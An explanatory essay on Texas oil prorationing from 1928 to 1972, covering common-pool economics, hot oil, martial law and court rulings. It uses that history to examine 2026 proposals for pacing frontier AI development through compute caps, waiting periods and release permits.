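# Lessons from state-enforced oil production limits for pacing frontier AI development

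## What were the state oil limits, and what is AI pacing?

From the late 1920s until 1972, Texas and several other American states limited how much oil each well could produce. The most important limits came from the Railroad Commission of Texas, an elected state agency whose monthly decisions affected the supply and price of oil far outside the state. In 2026, leaders and staff of several artificial intelligence (AI) companies asked government to help slow, or "pace", the development of the most capable AI systems. Such limits on AI are still mostly proposals, but the oil limits left a record of over forty years of what happened when a government rationed something that rival firms were racing to produce.

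### Oil, pressure and the rule of capture

Underground oil sits in the pores of rock such as sandstone, in gaps like those between potatoes in a bin, according to the Interstate Oil Compact Commission's *Oil for Today and for Tomorrow* (1952), a booklet for the general public. Natural gas and salt water share those gaps, and the oil moves into a well only when they push it there, sometimes with help from gravity. People long thought that oil lay in an underground lake, and some early oil law rested on that idea.

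That push is the reservoir's pressure, and operators can squander it. If they let the gas escape, or draw oil so fast that water breaks through to the wells, much of the oil stays in the rock for good or comes up only at a much higher cost. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Oil Wars* reports that careless drilling flooded more than half the wells at the Hendrick field in West Texas, making them useless within a year of the field's discovery. The commission also reports that around 1919 the US Bureau of Mines put the national loss at up to 80 percent of underground reserves. That is an upper estimate, from an agency whose director was then warning that government might have to step in. Such losses are called physical waste, a term that also covers oil and gas lost to leaks, fire and deliberate burning.

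A single owner of a whole reservoir would have good reason to maintain its pressure. Most reservoirs, however, lie beneath the land of many owners, and in Texas the rule of capture determined what each could take. Under that rule, oil belongs to whoever brings it up through a well on their own land, even if it flowed there from under a neighbour's. The Texas Supreme Court held in 1915 that a landowner owns the oil in place beneath the surface. But a neighbour who brought up oil that had drained from under that land owned it and owed nothing for the drainage, as the same court explained in a 1962 ruling summarised in the Railroad Commission of Texas' *History of the Railroad Commission 1960-1979*.

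Suppose two neighbours have wells into the same reservoir. If one produces slowly to preserve the pressure, the other can produce fast and draw oil across the boundary. The careful neighbour ends up with less oil, and the pressure falls anyway. So each has a reason to pump fast whatever the other does, although together they would recover more if both held back. Economists call this kind of resource a common pool, because several parties draw on it and each one's use leaves less for the rest. Charles V. Terrell, a chairman of the Railroad Commission, complained that operators "run their wells wide open, get neighbors' oil and soon bring in water", as quoted by the Texas State Library and Archives Commission.

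The most direct remedy is unitisation, in which the owners run the whole field as a single business under one operator and share the proceeds. It addresses the cause of the race, but owners must give up the right to drill and produce separately and agree on what each share is worth. *Oil and the Law of Capture*, a Resources magazine article adapted from a 1968 book, reports much resistance to unitisation as late as that year, especially among minor producers. The states mostly relied on limiting how much owners could take from their separate wells.

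### Prorationing, allowables and hot oil

Prorationing means dividing a permitted total of oil output among fields and wells. A well's or field's allowable is the amount it may lawfully produce in a given period. The Railroad Commission's first prorationing order, issued for the Hendrick field in 1928, limited the field to 150,000 barrels a day, about a fifth of what its wells could have produced. The commission divided the field into 40-acre units, then split half the total equally among them and the other half according to each unit's share of the field's production (Texas State Library and Archives Commission).

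In later decades Texans often spoke of allowables in days. According to Time's *Oil Texas Cut*, one cut in the late 1950s lowered the state's operating rate for March from eleven days to nine and reduced output from 182,000 wells by 513,814 barrels a day. The industry's independents asked for that cut. Independents were smaller firms that usually did only one of producing, transporting or refining oil, while the majors were large companies that did all three.

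A regulator can set the permitted total at the most a reservoir can produce without physical waste. It can also set the total at the amount it expects buyers to take at about the current price, which is called market-demand prorationing. Texas law forbade this practice for a time, then allowed it in 1932. The two approaches are hard to distinguish in practice because a cut that protects a reservoir also keeps oil off the market. The historical argument over whether the limits conserved oil or propped up its price starts from this overlap.

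Hot oil was oil produced or sold in breach of a limit. It looked the same as lawful oil, so the state needed paperwork to tell them apart. One such document was the tender, a permit to move a stated quantity of oil, which the holder got by proving that the oil was lawful. In May 1935 the Texas legislature declared hot oil contraband, which the state could confiscate and sell, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *History of the Railroad Commission 1866-1939*.

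### Why a railway regulator governed oil

Texas created the Railroad Commission to regulate railways. James S. Hogg won the governorship in 1890 largely on a promise to do so, according to *Railroad Commission*, Prindle's (2010) entry in the Handbook of Texas. The legislature set up the commission the following year and gave it authority over the rates and operations of railways, terminals and wharves. In 1894 it made the commission elective, with three commissioners serving overlapping six-year terms. The people who later decided how much oil Texas would produce were therefore elected politicians, and many of their voters lived in oil country.

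The commission began regulating oil through pipelines. According to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission, each oil company built lines that carried oil only from its own wells, which left other producers with a problem much like the one farmers and merchants had had with railways. In 1917 the legislature declared oil pipelines to be common carriers, meaning businesses that may not refuse to carry anyone's goods. The commission already supervised railways as common carriers, so it was put in charge of pipelines too. Two years later the legislature passed a law against wasting oil and gas, and it had the same agency enforce the law instead of creating a new one.

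The commission first used the 1919 law to regulate where people drilled, not how much they produced. Its Rule 37, adopted that November, set minimum distances between wells, mainly to reduce fire hazards and keep water from seeping into the oil-bearing rock. Limiting output was a much bigger job, and the agency started it with very few people. Its staff grew from 69 in 1930 to 566 by 1939, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission. The Railroad Commission of Texas has kept its name but has had no railway duties since 2005, according to its *RRC History*.

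The main dates in the history of the limits are these:

- **4 April 1928:** the Railroad Commission issues its first prorationing order, for the Hendrick field.
- **9 October 1930:** drillers discover the East Texas field, whose flood of oil soon helps to collapse the price.
- **12 November 1932:** the Texas legislature authorises the commission to limit output to market demand.
- **1935:** Congress passes the Connally Hot Oil Act, which puts federal enforcement behind state limits when oil crosses state lines.
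- **16 March 1972:** the commission sets a 100 percent allowable for the following month.

The last date marks the practical end of the limits, but not of the commission's power to impose them. The Texas Observer (2008) treats the March 1972 meeting as the end of American dominance of the world oil business, because Texas no longer had much production to hold back. Even at "100 percent", fields had an engineering ceiling. The Railroad Commission of Texas' *Railroad Commission Milestones* describes them producing every day of the year at their "maximum efficient rates". The commission withheld the increase from the East Texas field while it considered the matter further. In November 1976, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas, it cut the statewide figure to 99 percent, a reduction of 7,500 barrels a day, hoping to impress on the federal government the need for energy conservation and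 more domestic drilling.

### Frontier AI and pacing

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train such a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through a program and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Deploying a model means putting it to use after training, either externally, by releasing it to customers or the public, or internally, by having the company's own staff use it, for instance in research towards the next model.

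Internal deployment is central to the 2026 debate. If AI models do more and more of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI could advance too quickly for anyone to understand or control the results. This worry motivated *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

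Pacing means deliberately slowing or timing AI development or release without stopping it altogether. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used the word in roughly this sense in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" but giving companies adequate time to make their models safe and outside evaluators the chance to confirm it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability arrive in a given jurisdiction. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine onto it (quoted in Zvi, *The Pacing of the Frontier*).

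People who agree on the word "pacing" may still want quite different rules. A pause stops the improvement of frontier models for a time, including models that a company keeps to itself. Lifland and colleagues would enforce one by making companies use all their computing power to run existing models for outside users, leaving none for training. They count a temporary pause as a form of pacing, which makes it a borderline case. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied that the best course was to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

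A cap lets work continue up to a fixed limit, such as an amount of training compute, a share of a company's computing power, or a level of capability. Lifland and colleagues suggest, as one example, that companies devote at least 70 percent of their computing power to outside users and at least 25 percent to safety research they publish. If the two do not overlap, at most 5 percent remains for everything else. Of all the proposals, this is the closest to an oil allowable because it rations the use of capacity the firm already owns.

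A waiting period is a fixed delay between finishing a model and using it for a given purpose. Under Amodei's proposal, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to commercial pressure. Lifland and colleagues suggest nine months. Training can continue during the wait, as can research with older models, so Gould and Bostock (2026) expect modest effects in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In the simulation they used, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. These estimates depend on assumptions about how much AI speeds up AI research, which nobody can yet measure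 well.

A release permit is official approval that a developer must have before it offers a model to the public. Unless the law also restricted internal use, a company could keep an unapproved model in-house and use it to build the next one. The oil tender was a similar permit, required before oil could be shipped. But an official granting a tender had only to establish that the oil was within the limit, while an official approving a model would have to judge whether it was safe enough, which is harder to determine from records.

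All of these rules act on something a regulator can observe to try to control something it cannot observe. Lifland and colleagues, for example, call compute shares and delays imperfect proxies for risk. Similarly, the Railroad Commission counted barrels to protect pressure thousands of feet underground.

### How far the comparison goes

The oil limits can inform four questions about pacing: why competitors would ask the state to restrain them, how a regulator checks compliance, how production escapes the limits, and who benefits from them. For each question, the Texas record shows mechanisms in some detail, such as a quota formula that rewards drilling more wells or a permit that can be forged. These mechanisms might recur under similar conditions. But one historical case cannot predict an outcome, because we don't know what would have happened in the 1930s without the Railroad Commission.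 The results may owe as much to the Depression or the size of the East Texas field as to the rules.

Frontier AI also lacks the physical cause of the oil problem. Oil flows through rock, so an operator who pumps fast takes it from under a neighbour, whereas a company that trains a model takes nothing away from a rival's model. *Pacing the Frontier* does describe a similar trap, in which each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. That pressure comes from commercial and national rivalry, so a remedy that suited oil may not suit AI.

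## Why did oil producers want the state to limit output?

Suppose two leaseholders, Allen and Burke, have wells into the same reservoir. (A leaseholder pays a landowner, usually with a share of the oil, for the right to drill.) Each can pump slowly or fast. If both pump slowly, the reservoir's pressure lasts and they bring up 100,000 barrels in total. If both pump fast, much of the oil stays in the rock and they bring up only 60,000 in total. If only one pumps fast, the reservoir yields 80,000 barrels, 60,000 of them from the fast pumper's well.

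| | Burke pumps slowly | Burke pumps fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Allen pumps slowly** | Allen 50,000; Burke 50,000 | Allen 20,000; Burke 60,000 |
| **Allen pumps fast** | Allen 60,000; Burke 20,000 | Allen 30,000; Burke 30,000 |

Whatever Burke does, Allen gets 10,000 more barrels by pumping fast, and the same goes for Burke. So both pump fast and end up with 30,000 barrels each, when they could have had 50,000 each by both pumping slowly. A mutual promise to pump slowly doesn't help, since each would gain by breaking it. A rule that an outsider enforced on both would get each of them 20,000 more barrels. Allen can therefore sincerely ask for such a rule and still gain by cheating once it exists.

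These numbers are invented, but some people at the time believed the real losses were worse. The Federal Oil Conservation Board, which President Coolidge set up in 1924, estimated that competing owners recovered only 20 to 25 percent of the oil in a reservoir, while controlled withdrawal could recover 85 to 90 percent (Libecap and Wiggins 1984, *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool*). The 85 to 90 percent estimate was probably much too high. *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins 1985) cites a trade journal's 1957 estimate of 44 percent for fields under complete unitisation.

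The race also wasted money above ground. At the Hendrick field in West Texas, firms drilled one well per 10 acres, at $57,000 per well, though one per 80 acres would have drained the reservoir quickly. They also spent $3.8 million in five months on tanks for oil they had no immediate way to sell.

### Saving the reservoir and raising the price

The price of oil gave producers a second reason to want limits. Suppose two other owners, Carr and Dunn, have separate reservoirs that fast pumping doesn't harm. Each can sell 50,000 or 100,000 barrels this year. Buyers will pay $1 a barrel if 100,000 barrels reach the market, 60 cents if 150,000 do, and 40 cents if 200,000 do. If both hold back, each takes in $50,000. If both sell all they can, each takes in $40,000. But if only Carr holds back, Dunn takes in $60,000 and Carr $30,000.

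Carr and Dunn are in the same trap as Allen and Burke, and they too would welcome a rule that bound them both. Allen and Burke's rule can also benefit buyers, because it produces more oil in the end. But whatever Carr and Dunn don't sell this year stays safely in the ground, so their rule saves no oil from loss, and they gain at buyers' expense by selling less oil at a higher price.

The same limit on an oil field could both protect the reservoir and help raise the price of oil, so a producer's support for it doesn't reveal the motive. Which fields the producer wants limited is better evidence, because protecting a reservoir only requires a limit on that reservoir, while raising the price also requires limits on other producers' fields, including those in other states.

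Before late 1932, Texas law let the Railroad Commission act against physical waste but not against low prices, so oilmen had a legal reason to talk about reservoirs rather than prices. *Legal Planning of Petroleum Production*, a 1933 law journal article by Marshall and Meyers, quotes Robert Penn's testimony at a March 1931 hearing. Penn spoke for the Oil States Advisory Committee, which represented the governors of ten oil states. He said that the committee's aim was conservation and, when asked why it had not discussed price, replied, "Because our attorneys told us we could be concerned only with conservation." He then agreed that all oilmen cared about prices and said that the members had discussed them as individuals. Later that year, Governor Ross Sterling of Texas, a former president of the Humble oil company, was asked whether low prices were the reason for a special session on conservation.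 Sterling said yes, and told the legislators that they would not be there if oil were selling at $1 or $1.50.

The industry's vocabulary also reflects a concern with price. *Production Control In The Petroleum Industry*, a paper in the mining engineers' literature, defines overproduction as having so much crude oil that it does not fetch "a satisfactory and reasonable price". This evidence does not mean that the concern for reservoirs was insincere.

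### Why producers could not limit themselves

Producers first tried to limit their own output by contract. Libecap and Wiggins (1984) compare five large fields from the late 1920s and early 1930s to explain why agreements held on some and failed on others. Their main measure is ownership concentration, expressed as the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated. To calculate it, they square each firm's share of a field's wells, add the squares and divide one by the total.

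Six firms had completed 17 wells at the Yates field in West Texas by September 1927, and one firm had 71 percent of them. If the other five had one well each, the squares of the firms' shares add up to about 0.52, so Yates was as concentrated as a field with 1.9 firms of equal size.

| Field | Equivalent number of equal firms | Private agreement on output | When limits held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yates, Texas | 1.9 | Within two months of discovery | From the private agreement onwards |
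| Oklahoma City | 5.0 | Within one month | At first, until small firms arrived |
| Hendrick, Texas | 10.0 | None completed | Only under state control |
| Seminole, Oklahoma | 14.0 | None completed | Only under state control |
| East Texas | 64.6 | None completed | Only under troops in 1931 and federal codes in 1933 |

Size matters because it determines how much of the damage a firm does to itself. In a simplified form of Libecap and Wiggins' model, the cost of raising a barrel, c, goes up with the whole field's output, Q, because faster pumping lowers the pressure. A firm that produces a share s of the field's oil gains from pumping more until

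p = c(Q) + s × Q × c′(Q)

where p is the price and c′(Q) is how much one more barrel adds to the cost of every other. The damage to the whole field is Q × c′(Q), but the firm counts only its own share of it. A firm with 70 percent of the output counts 70 percent of the damage and has good reason to slow down. A firm with 1 percent counts almost none.

Small leaseholders also had little oil of their own to protect and could gain by draining their neighbours'. Seven firms in East Texas, with 94 acres between them, were producing 50,000 barrels a day, or roughly 500 barrels an acre, when the field's average was 10. Most of this oil had drained from under other people's land, and the firms went to court to keep producing it.

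In the Oklahoma City field, the largest firm began with 67 percent of the acreage, and the early operators agreed to limit drilling. Then explorers found that the field extended under the city, where the plots were tiny. Libecap and Wiggins count 57 firms that entered the field in the 26 months from December 1929, 45 of them with no more than four wells. The agreement collapsed, and the larger operators asked the state to impose limits. Producers who stayed out of such schemes benefited from them. In *Proration in Texas* (1931), David Donoghue remarked that the non-cooperators there had "benefited from the restrictions imposed elsewhere".

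Libecap and Wiggins conclude that private agreements worked when a field had the equivalent of fewer than five equal firms, that state enforcement worked up to about ten or twelve, and that beyond this only troops could control output. Evidence from five fields can support that order but hardly those thresholds. Seminole complied under state control with the equivalent of 14 equal firms. East Texas differed from the other fields in more than its number of owners, since it boomed during the Depression and its operators kept winning court orders against the limits. The paper does rule out some rival explanations. Drilling costs, for instance, don't explain the results, because wells were cheap at both Yates and East Texas and the outcomes were opposite.

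There is also some disagreement about Yates. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission relates that several large companies, including Gulf and Pure, stayed out of the voluntary plan there and that overproduction continued, whereas Libecap and Wiggins found full compliance. They worked from weekly trade reports and show that the field stayed below 150,000 barrels a day when its wells had tested at 4 million, so their account of the agreement's later months is the stronger. (Short tests like these overstated what a field could sustain.)

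Unitisation, which would have ended the race altogether, was even harder to agree on. By 1947 owners had fully unitised only 12 of some 3,000 American fields. They struggled to agree on their shares. Once a field runs as one business, nobody can tell which lease a barrel would have come from, so the owners must fix their shares permanently at the start. To do that, they must agree on what each lease is worth, but each firm knows things about its own lease that it can't prove to the others. At the Prentice field in West Texas, engineers' estimates of how porous the rock was differed by 60 to 100 percent, which helped delay agreement for nine years. Owners of the best leases had the most reason to hold out, either because they expected later production to prove them right or because the others might offer them more to join.

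Libecap and Wiggins tested this explanation by comparing three sets of rules between 1948 and 1975. On federal land, which made up much of Wyoming, the government encouraged firms to unitise before they drilled. Nobody yet knew which leases were good, so firms readily accepted shares based on acreage. Oklahoma let owners unitise only after they had developed a field, but from 1951 a 63 percent majority could force the rest to join. Texas required all owners to agree. In 1975, fully unitised fields produced 82 percent of Wyoming's oil, 38 percent of Oklahoma's and 20 percent of Texas's. Wyoming's lead over Texas was still about 59 percentage points after the economists adjusted for field size and age.

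The Texas figures reflect law as well as bargaining, because the state's antitrust laws effectively made unitisation illegal until 1949. Some owners also had good reason to hold out. Smith and Libecap (2000), in *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool*, argue that for some fields there may be no plan that leaves every owner better off, in which case compulsion would harm someone. Mohan and Goorha (2011), in *Competition and Unitization in Oil Extraction*, add that unit contracts are always incomplete and can cause losses themselves.

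A production quota avoided the valuation problem because every firm kept its lease and wells, so nobody had to value them. The owners still had to decide how to divide the permitted total, and large firms often won small firms' agreement by accepting a formula that favoured the small firms. Quotas also had to be enforced, and private enforcement raised a legal difficulty. The Yates operators' own agreement was working, but they asked the Railroad Commission to take it over because they feared prosecution.

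### The 1929 plan

Producers feared antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree among themselves to restrict output or fix prices. The main federal statute is the Sherman Act of 1890, and the industry's largest attempt to limit its own output conflicted with it.

The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's national association, changed its mind about limits within a few years. When Coolidge created the Federal Oil Conservation Board, oilmen testified that the industry had no problems and, through the API, stripped the board of its enforcement powers, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission. By 1929 they wanted the board's protection. On 27 March 1929 the API's directors approved a plan to cut crude oil production to its average daily level in 1928, according to a wire report in the Manawatu Standard's *Late Commercial* (1929). TIME's *No Oil Compromise*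 put production at about 900 million barrels in 1928 and on course for a billion in 1929. On those round figures, the plan would have cut output by about 270,000 barrels a day, more than the 200,000 by which it was exceeding consumption.

Such a target has much more to do with the market than with geology, because the national total for 1928 didn't show how much any particular reservoir could safely produce. The plan also came before the Wall Street crash and the discovery of the East Texas oil field, so neither event started the push for limits.

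The producers asked the Federal Oil Conservation Board to approve their agreement, and the board asked the Attorney General, William Mitchell, whether it could. According to the Department of the Interior's *The States Act for Oil Conservation*, he answered that the board had no such power. He added that the producers would not have asked unless they knew that their agreement "could not safely be made" without a federal official's approval. TIME reported in June that Mitchell had ruled the agreement a probable breach of the antitrust laws. In the words the department quotes, however, he only declined to give the producers immunity and left them to face the risk.

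Some producers were willing to risk a court challenge. Ralph Holmes, president of the Texas Company (later Texaco), proposed to go ahead and let the courts decide whether the restraint was in the public interest, as TIME's *Conservation Roundabout* reported. The Hoover administration instead suggested that each state limit production within its own borders. The states could then join their limits in a compact, a kind of treaty between states that needs the consent of Congress. President Hoover called governors and oilmen to Colorado Springs in June 1929 to discuss the idea. According to the Interior Department's account, the industry wasn't ready for this then, but two years later, after drillers had found the East Texas field, state action was "admittedly the proper course".

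### The East Texas boom

In October 1930 the prospector Columbus "Dad" Joiner struck oil on a farm in Rusk County. The field was 43 miles long and about five miles wide, the largest yet discovered. The oil lay only 3,500 feet down, so a well cost about $26,000, compared with $155,000 at Oklahoma City. Many people owned the land, and they leased it in small pieces, some under five acres. By March 1931, 147 firms had completed wells or were drilling them. By early 1933 there were over 1,000 firms and 10,000 wells.

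Output rose almost as quickly. East Texas was producing more than 300,000 barrels a day in June 1931. Libecap and Wiggins give 738,035 barrels a day for that August, more than a quarter of the national total, and date the peak of 1,074,180 to May 1933. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission puts output at over a million barrels a day by August 1931, which looks too early.

The price of oil collapsed, though not as far as people usually say. Accounts of 1931 give lows of 2 to 10 cents a barrel, but these are prices for different things. The posted price is what a large buyer publicly offers for a given grade. The lowest average posted price that Marshall and Meyers list for crude from the Mid-Continent region, which includes Oklahoma, Kansas and much of Texas, is 18 cents, in July 1931. This fits with the Federal Oil Conservation Board's remark that prices in mid-1932, when oil was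 posted at over 90 cents, were five times the lows of the year before.

The lower figures come from East Texas. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *Clifford Mooers to Sterling, June 5, 1931* gives lows of 10 cents for crude and 3 cents for hot oil. Donoghue (1932), in *Proration in Texas in 1931*, gives 5 cents for the period after the commission's order of 2 July and blames new wells and the many operators who broke the order, so hot oil probably helped to lower that price. The State Library's longer history gives prices of 6 cents and then 2 cents that summer but doesn't specify whether the oil was lawful. Both are below the library's 10-cent low for ordinary crude, which suggests that they were prices for hot oil or for oil that had to be sold at once, rather than the going rate for Texas oil.

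Most producers were losing money even at the posted price, because a barrel cost about 80 cents to produce. Much of that was presumably the cost of drilling. Once a well was flowing by itself, the next barrel cost very little, so producers were better off selling it for 5 cents than not selling it.

Debt made operators pump harder as the price fell. Marshall and Meyers explain that a typical independent operator had borrowed much of the $20,000 to $30,000 that a well cost, had to repay it within three or four years, and owed an eighth of the income to the landowner. To repay $25,000 over four years, the well had to produce about 20 barrels a day at $1 a barrel and nearly 200 at 10 cents, even before interest, taxes and running costs. An operator with such debts could lose the well if output was limited.

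### Who wanted limits and who fought them

The major oil companies were the steadiest supporters of limits because they held large shares of the fields and so bore much of the damage from lost pressure. On the Seminole field in May 1927, the 16 operators who voted to restrain drilling had 73 percent of the wells. Four voted against, and three of those had only two of the 447 wells between them. In East Texas, the commission appointed an umpire to set and enforce quotas. The operators were supposed to cover the expense, but only the large firms paid. Four of the field's largest firms told the legislature that they would accept any bill that limited output, however it divided the total.

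A high crude price was less obviously good for companies that also bought crude for their refineries. But the majors paid posted prices, while small refineries bought hot oil for as little as half that and, the majors believed, turned it into cut-price gasoline. The majors wanted everyone to pay the same price, though they did not always agree on what it should be. When Sun Oil led a rise in posted prices to $1.04 in October 1932, several of the Standard Oil companies refused to follow.

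Independents with wells in older fields often sided with the majors in supporting limits. Edwin Reeser, who headed the API in 1929, ran an independent company in Tulsa. Many older wells pumped only a few barrels a day and were unprofitable at East Texas prices. The Oil States Advisory Committee warned in April 1931 that low prices would force owners to abandon hundreds of thousands of small wells, and argued that limits would prevent monopoly by keeping independents in competition (Department of the Interior). State governments also had a reason to support limits, since they were losing tax revenue.

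The new operators in East Texas, where small firms held 85 percent of the leases, also claimed to be defending the independent, against the majors. When Humble offered to build a pipeline and buy from everyone equitably if they combined their holdings into 20-acre units, they refused. Their leader, Carl Estes, a newspaper editor in Tyler, called the majors "pirates" and the limits an attack on private property. He worked with Dan Moody, a lawyer who had been governor of Texas in 1929 and had promptly accepted Hoover's invitation to Colorado Springs. They hired a train of thirteen Pullman cars to take protesters to a commission hearing in Austin. When the commission limited the field to 90,000 barrels a day in April 1931, they quickly got a court order against it.

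The small operators had a better case against quotas than their opponents admitted. A quota threatened a firm that had just borrowed to drill on five acres in a way that it did not threaten Humble, and Humble's offer would have tied the small firm to a single large buyer. Many Texans also distrusted any scheme that might help big business or raise gasoline prices. But the argument from property rights left out the fact that much of the oil produced on a small tract came from under other people's land.

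Independent refiners joined the opposition because they needed plenty of cheap crude and mostly had few wells of their own. Some producers worked closely with refiners. In *MacMillan v. Railroad Commission of Texas* (1931), a federal lawsuit against the limits, Alfred MacMillan claimed that his East Texas wells could produce 50,000 barrels a day. He had contracted to sell large quantities to the MacMillan Petroleum Company, a refiner, which had promised oil to others. In Oklahoma, the Champlin Refining Company similarly argued that nothing would go to waste because its refinery could use everything its wells produced.

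By August 1931, low oil prices had frightened some opponents of production limits. On the 14th, 1,200 producers met in Tyler and voted unanimously to ask Governor Sterling for martial law in the oilfield, so that soldiers would hold down everyone's production, including their own. Many operators still resisted. Libecap and Wiggins found more than 50 firms in lawsuits against the East Texas limits or on lists of violators between 1931 and 1933, and only one of them was among the field's 24 largest.

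## How did the limits become lawful?

The operators who took the Railroad Commission to court had a strong legal argument. A state agency has only the powers the legislature gives it, and the Commission had no power over prices. In March 1929 the legislature had even amended its 1919 law against waste to say that waste "shall not be construed to mean economic waste", a loose term for the losses producers suffer when a glut drives down the price.

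Seven months later the Railroad Commission of Texas, by its own account, limited production in the Panhandle field to market demand anyway. In August 1930 it did the same for the whole state, capping output at 750,000 barrels a day, about 50,000 less than the year before. It defended such limits by arguing that a glut causes physical waste. In the order at issue in *Danciger Oil & Refining Co. v. Railroad Commission* (1932), for example, it found that surplus oil leaked and evaporated in storage, and that wells with buyers ran freely while wells without them stood idle, which wasted gas pressure. A 1931 bill to explicitly allow market-demand prorationing failed in the legislature, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission.

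### The MacMillan ruling

The commission's 1931 limits for East Texas would have held Alfred MacMillan's wells to 1,455 barrels a day, about 3 percent of what he said they could produce. On 28 July 1931 three federal judges ruled in his favour. The commission's lawyers had argued that its motives were irrelevant if the order prevented physical waste. MacMillan's lawyers accepted this in principle, so the case depended on what the order did.

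The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas found that the commission had never tested how fast the field's wells could safely flow. One witness said that the commission had set the total "so low as definitely to be on the safe side". The judges observed that the same reasoning would have let it shut the wells down altogether. They also had a letter in which the commission's chief supervisor urged pipeline companies and other buyers to refuse any oil produced above the limits and to buy the rest at close to the posted price. They concluded that the commission was trying to match supply to demand, and that any physical waste it prevented was an accidental by-product. The legislature had withheld the power to match supply to demand, so the orders were void as to MacMillan. The judges did not decide whether the legislature could constitutionally have granted that power.

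The judges were too dismissive of the engineering. They called the idea that slow production keeps water out of a field "largely theory and speculation", although they conceded that slow production might have some effect. But the commission was poorly placed to prove them wrong, because it employed one engineer and no geologists. An order based on tests of the field would have been much harder to strike down.

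The legislature was in special session when the ruling came. On 12 August the legislature gave the commission stronger powers against physical waste and made injunctions harder to obtain, but barred it from limiting production to market demand, "either directly or indirectly". Time reported that the legislators had achieved nothing in 28 days and acted only after Governor Sterling threatened martial law.

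### Martial law in East Texas

The new law replaced the old one at once, but the commission had to give ten days' notice of a hearing before it could issue new limits. The East Texas Chamber of Commerce's *Martial Law in East Texas* (1932), a pamphlet in support of the governor, says that the commission called its hearing for 25 August and that the wells ran without restraint in the meantime. The producers and landowners who petitioned Sterling for troops cited this gap in regulation. They also complained of burning gas, fatal fires, unpaid royalties, and buyers who paid less than a tenth of what the oil was worth.

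Sterling declared martial law in Gregg, Rusk, Smith and Upshur counties from 17 August and sent about 1,100 Texas National Guard soldiers, who had shut every well in the field by noon the next day. In his proclamation he said that an organised group of producers was in insurrection against the conservation laws. He also said that there were too few civil officers to make the producers obey, that the producers' waste had enraged the public, and that the commission needed time to hold its hearing.

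Sterling's critics could point to his past at Humble, one of the large companies that wanted limits. The Guard's commander, Jacob Wolters, worked for another, the Texas Company, and had warned the special session that uncontrolled production would bankrupt producers and empty the state treasury. These ties don't prove that the two men acted for the companies, since many independents had also asked for troops. Sterling later testified that he had not issued his orders to affect prices. That is hard to believe, because in July he had given low prices as the reason for the special session. Governor Murray of Oklahoma, who had sent troops into his own state's fields two weeks earlier, said openly that they would stay until oil reached a dollar a barrel.

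Before the shutdown, which lasted until 5 September, geologists had disagreed over whether East Texas was one reservoir or several. According to the East Texas Chamber of Commerce, wells on the edge of the field that had never flowed began to flow once the others stopped, which persuaded even the sceptics that the field was a single pool.

The wells reopened under a new commission order, which limited the field to about 400,000 barrels a day and each well to 225. As operators drilled more wells, the commission lowered the limit per well to 185 barrels and then 165. On 13 October a federal judge temporarily barred the commission from limiting one group of operators to less than 5,000 barrels per well. Sterling responded by taking over the limits himself. He ordered Wolters to enforce the same 165-barrel limit by military command, and by December he had cut it to 100.

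Three federal judges ruled against the governor in February 1932, and in December the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld their ruling in *Sterling v. Constantin*. There had been no riot or uprising, the courts were open, and nobody had produced evidence of dynamite or of a threat against any particular property. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes accepted that a governor may decide when to call out troops and has wide discretion in putting down disorder, but he held that courts may examine whether an emergency justified what the troops did to private rights. The governor had used soldiers to impose a restriction that a federal court had just suspended, when they should have been helping that court do its work.

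The justices assumed that Texas law allowed Sterling to declare martial law, and ruled only that he could not use it to regulate the lawful production of oil. Time's *Business* column overstated the ruling when it reported that he had exceeded his authority in declaring martial law. Martial law had kept output down for six months but had given the limits no lasting legal basis. After the February ruling, the troops could keep the peace but could not enforce quotas. During 1932, court injunctions held up all 19 of the Railroad Commission's prorationing orders, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission.

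### Champlin and the law of November 1932

Oklahoma's statute, by contrast, had since 1915 defined waste to include economic waste and production in excess of "reasonable market demands". In *Champlin Refining Co. v. Corporation Commission*, decided in May 1932, the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the Constitution allowed such limits, a question the judges in *MacMillan* had left open.

Champlin was a good test of the physical waste argument because the company, with its own pipelines, steel tanks and refinery, seemed to waste nothing. Yet the state held its Oklahoma City wells to about 6 percent of what they could produce. Justice Pierce Butler wrote that full production would still have caused waste. The company's wells would have used up the pool's gas pressure and forced its neighbours to pump faster too. Many of them had no pipeline, buyer or proper tank, so they would have put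 the surplus in open earth pits, where oil seeped away, evaporated or burned. A limit based on market demand could therefore prevent physical waste, and the state could impose it even on a careful producer.

The company also argued that the state was fixing prices. The justices accepted the trial court's finding that it was not, noting that the state had never limited production below market demand and that oil had fallen from over $2 a barrel to 35 cents while the limits were in force. But neither fact shows that the limits had no effect on the price. How much oil buyers want depends on its price, so a regulator who allows only what they will take at today's price is helping to stop that price from falling. And although Oklahoma failed to hold up the price of oil in a national glut, the price might have fallen even further without the limits.

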